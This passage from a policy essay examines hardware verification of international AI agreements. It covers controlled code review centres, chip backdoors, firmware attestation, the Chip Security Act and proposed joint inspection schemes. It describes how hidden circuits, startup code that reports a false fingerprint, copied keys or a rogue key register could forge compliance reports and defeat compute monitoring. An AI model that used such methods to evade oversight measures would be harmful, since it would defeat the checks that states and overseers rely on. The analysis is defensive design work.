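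Both studies of the Bochum pictures assumed an honest designer and looked for tampering between the designer and the finished chip. A state that hosts a rival's verification chips cannot assume the designer is honest, so it would need to trace the pictures back to the design code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this among the unsolved research problems.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to make the review easier. One is to use a programmable chip, a regular grid of identical blocks that the owner configures after manufacture. The uniformity might make irregularities easier to spot, and outsiders could audit the configuration separately. The other is to put processors from three manufacturers in each device, run the same instructions on all of them and accept the majority result. A hidden change in one manufacturer's processor could then not falsify the result by itself,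 though it might still be enough to sabotage the device.

Destructive inspection also produces weak evidence. The inspector ends up with pictures and a ruined chip, and outsiders cannot be sure that the pictures came from that chip. Flashbots worries that someone could frame a manufacturer this way.

### Firmware and secret keys

A chip with clean circuits can still run bad firmware. The first instructions a chip runs when it starts are often fixed permanently during manufacture. This helps a reviewer, because nobody can change the instructions later, but it also means that a software update can't repair any flaws in them. Researchers have found such a flaw in startup code that Apple built into its devices.

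The rest of the firmware is replaceable, and reviewers can read its source and match it to a binary, as the Banbury staff tried to do. They then need to know which firmware a chip in a data centre abroad is running. The chip calculates a fingerprint of its firmware, a short number that changes if any part of the firmware changes. It signs the number with its secret key and sends it to the inspectors, who compare it with the number for the approved version. If they do not trust the designer to supply that number, both states could simulate a correct startup together and record the number it produces.

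Malicious startup code could report the approved number instead of its own, just as Thompson's compiler hid its changes. To check for this, inspectors would have to take sampled chips apart and read the memory that holds the startup code. The host might also start a chip with approved firmware and change it after the check. A counter in the hardware could record any time spent running unapproved firmware, and inspectors could send queries at random times or use electricity meters to confirm that the chip had stayed on. Petrie and Aarne note that Secure Boot is not completely resistant to physical attack, which is a serious limitation when the host keeps the chip in its own building.

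All of these reports rely on the secret key, and examining a key does not show whether someone has copied it. Manufacturers commonly create the key outside the chip and then store it inside, which lets them keep a copy that no photograph of the chip would reveal. It is safer for the chip to create its own key, either from electrical noise or from the tiny irregularities that make every chip unique. If it does so only after delivery, the companies that handled it earlier had no chance to copy the key.

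Reviewers can confirm in the design that only the chip's own random number generator can write to the key store, and they can compare the layout with sampled chips. They can also test whether the generator's output looks random, but a rigged generator could pass the test while producing numbers its maker can predict.

Inspectors also need a register of the keys that belong to genuine chips. Whoever maintains it could add a key that belongs to no chip, and anyone holding that key could sign compliance reports from an ordinary computer.

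## Whether controlled review suits AI verification chips

Four arrangements have now given outsiders access to unpublished code, each on different terms.

| | Huawei's centre in Banbury | Kaspersky's transparency centres | Microsoft's Government Security Program | Russian certification reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the site | Huawei | Kaspersky | Microsoft | Usually the supplier |
| Who picks what to review | The NCSC, from a programme drawn up with operators and the centre | The visitor, from what Kaspersky offers | The visitor, from what Microsoft offers | The Russian agency names the product, but the supplier may limit the code |
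| How complete the access is | Partial code until 2017, then apparently all of it, all year round | Code of products on customers' machines, plus detection rules, during visits | Selected code online, with visits of up to two weeks | Varies; Cisco showed only small parts |
| Whether anyone matches code to product | Yes, for eight builds in 2019 and eight in 2020, possibly the same ones | Visitors can, with the company's help | Visitors can, for single components | No published evidence |
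| Who publishes findings | The Oversight Board, until 2021 | No visitor appears to have done so | No reviewer appears to have done so | Suppliers announce what they choose |
| What governments did next | Britain banned new Huawei 5G equipment and ordered operators to remove the old | The United States banned sales, and Germany advised users to switch | China, one of the participants, favoured domestic software | The US Congress told Pentagon suppliers to disclose such reviews |

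In all four cases the supplier kept the code and usually controlled the building where it was reviewed. Outsiders who doubted a finding could not repeat the review. The findings influenced governments less than sanctions, distrust of the supplier's home state and a preference for domestic products did. Russia's reviews had the most direct effect on suppliers, because a company that refused one could lose its chance to sell there.

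In these cases, mainly the buyer distrusted the supplier. With an AI verification chip, the state that hosts the chip and the state that relies on its reports would distrust each other. Britain could also stop buying from Huawei, but a state that wants evidence about a rival's data centres has to deal with whatever chips the rival has installed there.

### The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act

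In 2025 China suspected that Nvidia's H20 chip contained a tracker or a remote off switch, and a host state might be similarly suspicious of an AI verification chip. Neither Nvidia's denial nor the documents that China's regulator demanded could have settled the question, because a company that hid a function in a chip would also leave it out of the documents.

A controlled review might have gone further. Chinese engineers could have read the design code for the parts that control startup, power and communication, then compared the design with chips from Chinese data centres. But the design of a commercial chip contains many trade secrets, and Nvidia would probably have needed American permission to show it to them.

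The regulator's worry had a basis in the Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress had introduced in May 2025. The bill would require a way of knowing where exported AI chips are. It would accept inspections of data centres, sworn statements from companies, or a signal that the chip sends when it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

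The American chip industry's trade association, whose members include Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to locate a chip by measuring how long it takes to respond to trusted servers at known places. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within ten milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. The chip has to sign its response with its own key, because otherwise a computer nearer the server could answer for it.

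By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed to include it in the final text shortly before his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) dates that hearing to 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

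Three days before the hearing, Nvidia said that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

American law may therefore soon openly require one of the two functions that China's regulator feared in 2025. The bill does not give anyone the power to switch a chip off. Foster, however, plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. A government that controlled the licences could use them to switch chips off.

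Reviewers look for functions that a supplier has hidden. If the supplier announces a tracker, reviewers can confirm that it reports only a location, and only to the named recipient. That is useful, but the host may well refuse the chip anyway.

### What the designers of verification hardware propose

Most people who design AI verification hardware want more openness than a transparency centre offers. The flexHEG papers, a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", focus on a small guarantee processor that checks what an AI chip is doing, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering. Petrie and Aarne want the processor's design to be open source, so that outsiders can look for backdoors.

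The last part of the series, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), discusses how rival states could come to trust one design. The quickest way would be to have international experts examine an existing commercial design, which is close to controlled review. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would be enough, because chipmakers build their security functions into other proprietary parts, plan for less capable attackers than a hostile state, and hurry products to market. They would rather start from non-profit open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which designs security chips.

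Open designs can hide weaknesses too. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two published encryption standards, and Aarne and Petrie use this to argue that reviewers need the reason for every design choice as well as the design. The best way to get the reasons is for rival states to design the module together. An engineer who wanted to insert a flaw would then have to justify that choice over the alternatives to people who suspect her. Visitors to a reading room see only the finished design, in which a deniable backdoor looks like a mistake.

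If two states cannot work together, each could build a processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both. If the processors gave different results, the device would lock. Neither state could then falsify a result alone, although either could lock the device by making its own processor give a different result. The second processor might raise the overhead from 5 to 10 per cent, which Aarne and Petrie think would not rule out the design.

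*Verifying International Agreements on AI* favours separate monitoring devices over functions inside the AI chip, partly because a maker can optimise a separate device for security. Every party would use the same simple, open-source design, and the state hosting the devices would watch their manufacture and scan them. For parts that must stay secret, the paper mentions technology that could test a design without disclosing it. That technology would have to run on a computer that the reviewing state already trusts for other reasons, so rivals cannot use it to establish that initial trust.

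*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, takes a similar position. It argues that rivals must develop parts of the verification technology either jointly, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear weapons verification, or in the open. Open development would let other countries, companies and the public attack the design, with cash prizes for finding flaws. According to the report, even the United States and China, working together, might miss a flaw that this wider group would catch.

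*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, advises researchers to put a very low priority on chips that two rival states could both trust. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In the paper's scheme, a state treats any foreign chip as untrusted "even if inspected".

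The scheme works around the problem in four steps:

1. A device on a data centre's network cable computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the data that passes. Only the fingerprints go to the inspecting state, and the host keeps the data.
2. A glass splitter gives the host a copy of everything the device sends. The host recomputes the fingerprints and confirms that nothing else has left.
3. Later, the inspecting state picks some fingerprints at random. The host must feed the matching data into a sealed room on its own premises.
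4. In that room, computers belonging to each state rerun the work separately. A result leaves only if they agree.

The two states jointly inspect only the glass splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures. A splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so an inspector with a microscope can check it for additions. *If you can't trust then verify*, a commentary on the scheme, shares its premise that rivals can agree to physical inspection but probably not to a common chip. The sealed room also removes the need for a data centre that both sides trust. The institute's earlier *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggested that such a data centre might require new AI hardware.

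Cankaya's paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks specialists to find mistakes in it. Its proposal still requires some controlled review, because the host has foreign devices on its premises, but both sides only have to understand something much simpler than a processor. In exchange, people, cameras or sensors have to watch the equipment as long as it runs.

Nobody seems to have published a plan in 2026 for a permanent AI chip laboratory like Banbury, and Cankaya's joint inspection of simple parts comes closest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes on-site inspection as ready for use but labour-intensive. It also cites a judgement that the highest level of auditing, which includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips, is not yet feasible.

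The principle has attracted some Chinese interest. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's centre for international security, Dong calls for verification that is "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Dong is writing about AI models, so the article is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept for hardware.

### The case for controlled review

The makers of leading AI chips are unlikely to publish everything about them. Designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC stay ahead partly because of trade secrets, and *Verification for International AI Governance* expects them and their governments to resist any check that exposes those secrets. Controlled review lets a company show a design without giving it to every competitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that spies have reportedly stolen much of the leading AI chip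 technology already, so a deliberate, limited disclosure would do less harm than it seems.

A verification module's code could also be much shorter than that of Huawei's products, which GCHQ thought too long for anyone to check completely, because the module only has to measure, compute fingerprints and sign reports. Some hypervisors, programs that keep several systems apart on one computer, have tens of thousands of lines of code, whereas Linux has millions. One security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expected such a hypervisor to be good enough for high-stakes use after extensive auditing. However, these hypervisors are open source, so the example supports keeping the module small more than it supports keeping it secret.

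Speed is probably the best argument for controlled review. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if a chipmaker began now to build new verification hardware into its AI processors, the older processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to drop out of leading AI development. Reviewers could start on an existing design as soon as its maker agreed. States that wanted an agreement within a year or two might have to choose between a closed module that their experts had examined and no module at all.

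### The case against

A closed design gets few reviewers, although the record of chip security suggests that it needs many. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware for protecting keys and confidential work, even though both companies are experienced and have strong reasons to get such hardware right. An expert interviewed for the same study described a laboratory that does about 90 per cent of its attack testing on open-source hardware, because it is easier to study and its makers are more willing to fix what the testers find. This is one anecdote, but it is consistent with Huawei's slowness to act on what Banbury found.

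The supplier would also control what reviewers see. The centre in Banbury discovered that Huawei's code was incomplete only by trying to rebuild a product. Reviewers of a chip could not do that, so they would find it harder to notice a missing design file.

Updates are another difficulty, because by default the maker holds the key that signs new firmware. A flaw that no update can fix would be worse, because the hardware would have to be replaced. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing four million AI processors whose security is flawed would cost 120 billion dollars, at 30,000 dollars each. This is a good reason to keep the verification module separate from the processor, because states could then replace only the module, which is cheaper.

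Export controls, which threatened the work at Banbury, might stop a joint centre from opening. An American company would probably need a licence to show advanced chip designs to Chinese officials, and Congress is moving towards tighter controls. The AI Overwatch Act, attached to the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, is meant to block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, as Eastland reported. If Washington won't let China buy a chip, it seems unlikely to let Chinese engineers read the design.

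Reviewers who find a flaw may also prefer to exploit it rather than report it. Russia had some reason to report flaws in ArcSight, because some of its own organisations relied on it. But a state that found a way to forge a verification module's reports could break the agreement while its rival kept to it. It would have a reason to report the flaw only if it thought the rival might find the same one.

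These objections seem to rule out a closed module as the main source of trust between rivals. They are weaker if controlled review covers only the parts that nobody will publish and the rest is open.

### An open module beside a closed AI processor

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chipmaker could set aside a separate block for verification and open it to outside auditors, while keeping the rest of the processor secret. Suppose two states agree to limit training on a certain group of processors to 1,000 hours, and one of them secretly runs them for 3,000.

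If the open module takes its figures from the closed processor, the processor can report a false number, such as 1,000 hours, and the module will sign it. This can happen even if everyone who read the module's code found it correct. The module therefore needs evidence that does not come from the processor.

For this reason Petrie and Aarne prefer to have the module replace the network interface controller, the part through which a processor exchanges data with other machines, so that the data has to pass through the module. Large training runs use many processors that exchange data constantly, so the 2,000 hidden hours would show up as traffic that the host had not declared. A job small enough for one processor would not produce this traffic, but it would matter much less to an agreement about large-scale AI.

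This arrangement has drawbacks. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the fastest links between AI processors are proprietary, and some makers package them with the chips. Someone would have to redesign that hardware before a device could tap all the traffic. The device can use the data only if the data is unencrypted or the host shares the key. The open module would then handle some of the host's most valuable secrets in readable form, so a backdoor in it would be worse for the host than one in an ordinary network card.

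A separate device on a visible cable would be harder for the supplier to install as a decoy than a block inside the chip, because an inspector can follow the cable.

The mixed design does very little to address worries like China's about the H20. Even if the module works as claimed, that does not show whether the closed processor next to it contains a tracker or off switch. The host could block the processor's communications, since both a tracker and a remote off switch depend on them. But this would not stop an off switch that works by timer. A data centre that serves customers also has to accept data from outside, and a command can be hidden in ordinary data, as the secret string was for the D-Link router.

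Controlled review could help here if reviewers examined only the parts of the closed processor that could receive a command, keep time or cut the power, and not its calculating circuits. They would still need evidence that the maker had shown them all such parts, and would have the same difficulty comparing a design with a modern chip.

The design works best if each state uses its own processors. China would then not have to worry about foreign processors, and both states would need to trust only the module. Current policy is pushing in that direction, since Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. However, the Americans would then be inspecting modules on Chinese processors whose speed they know only from the maker's figures, so they would need another way to check how much work those processors can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests comparing new devices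 with known ones or taking samples apart.

### An illustration of staffing

Banbury's published figures give a rough illustration, not a forecast, of how many people a joint centre would need. The laboratory had 39 staff at the end of 2019 and completed 42 product evaluations that year, or about 0.93 person-years per evaluation. In 2020, when the pandemic kept people out of the building, the same number of staff completed 24, or about 1.6 person-years each.

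Suppose that every firmware release for a verification module takes as much effort to review as one of those evaluations, and that each module gets four releases a year. Three manufacturers with two designs each would then produce 24 releases a year. The table gives the staff one state would need, rounded up. Two states with separate teams would need twice as many.

| Situation | Releases a year | Staff at the 2019 rate | Staff at the 2020 rate |
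|---|---|---|---|
| One module design for everybody | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Six designs | 24 | 23 | 39 |
| Six designs, each in five versions | 120 | 112 | 195 |

The number of versions affects the labour required more than the rate of work does. Five versions is a reasonable assumption, because Britain's four operators had five versions of one Huawei base station. A common module would save more labour than any improvement the centre could plausibly make to its tools.

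The estimate could be too high, because it counts all of Banbury's staff as working on product evaluations, although they also matched builds and tested copies of operators' networks. A module should also contain far less code than a base station. But the estimate could be too low, because a search for disguised backdoors would take longer than Banbury's largely automated evaluations. It also leaves out the people who would photograph sample chips and check them against the design, and Banbury gives no guide to how many would be needed. A team of four would be too small in any case, because it would depend on one or two people for each skill.

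Hiring might be slower than the table suggests. Over nine months in 2015 the laboratory gained eight people from 359 applications. At that pace a new centre would need more than three and a half years to fill 39 posts, even if nobody left. Six people resigned from Banbury in 2019. Petrie and Aarne want verification hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027. States that want reviewers by then would have to borrow them from existing agencies, many of which also do offensive work.

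### Terms for a joint centre

A centre that both states could use would need at least the following terms, each of which addresses a problem in the earlier cases.

- Neither state and no chipmaker owns the centre alone, and both states exempt it from their trade controls in writing. Huawei owned the Banbury laboratory, so the American listing of Huawei covered the laboratory too.
- Each state decides by itself which designs, releases and chips its team examines. In 2020 an unexplained contractual matter restricted the NCSC's choice of Huawei products.
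- The maker delivers design files, source code, build tools and change records before it ships any module, and reviewers test the delivery by rebuilding the firmware. Huawei promised all its code only after six years, and its records were too poor to show how faults had arisen.
- Everyone uses the same module and the same firmware, which spares reviewers the work that Huawei's many versions caused.
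- A module counts as evidence only after reviewers have matched its installed firmware to the source. When the Banbury centre first matched a Huawei binary, no British network was running it.
- No update takes effect until both states have signed it, and they agree beforehand on a deadline for urgent repairs. Kaspersky could send customers a new detection rule the day after a visitor had read the old ones.
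- Reviewers report every flaw to both states and the maker at the same time, and the published parts of the design carry cash prizes for outsiders who find flaws. Russian laboratories had to report flaws to their government, and nobody outside could check what it did with them.
- A maker that delivers late may not install more modules until it has caught up. Huawei was often late and, as far as the published reports show, paid no penalty.
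- The centre can withdraw approval from a module with a serious flaw that the maker has not repaired. The Oversight Board could only advise, and one operator installed a system despite problems with its evaluation.
- The centre publishes a report every year that neither state can stop. Britain had the best public record of the four cases, and it ended after 2021 when the government stopped publishing.

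Some of these terms conflict. If both states must sign an update, either can delay a repair, and a state exploiting a flaw would have reason to. The centre could limit the damage by suspending the module after the deadline, so that a state that blocks a repair also loses its rival's reports. Prizes for outsiders work only for published designs, which is another reason to confine the secret part to the processor.

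The exemption from trade controls would be the hardest to obtain, because no chipmaker can grant it and Congress is about to tighten the rules. A trial outside any treaty would be easier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes using checks on exported chips to test methods that a later AI agreement could adopt. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would be a natural candidate for a first review. Governments whose cloud companies will have to run the software have good reason to ask what it reports to Washington, and Nvidia could let their specialists read the code, rebuild it and compare their build with the installed version.
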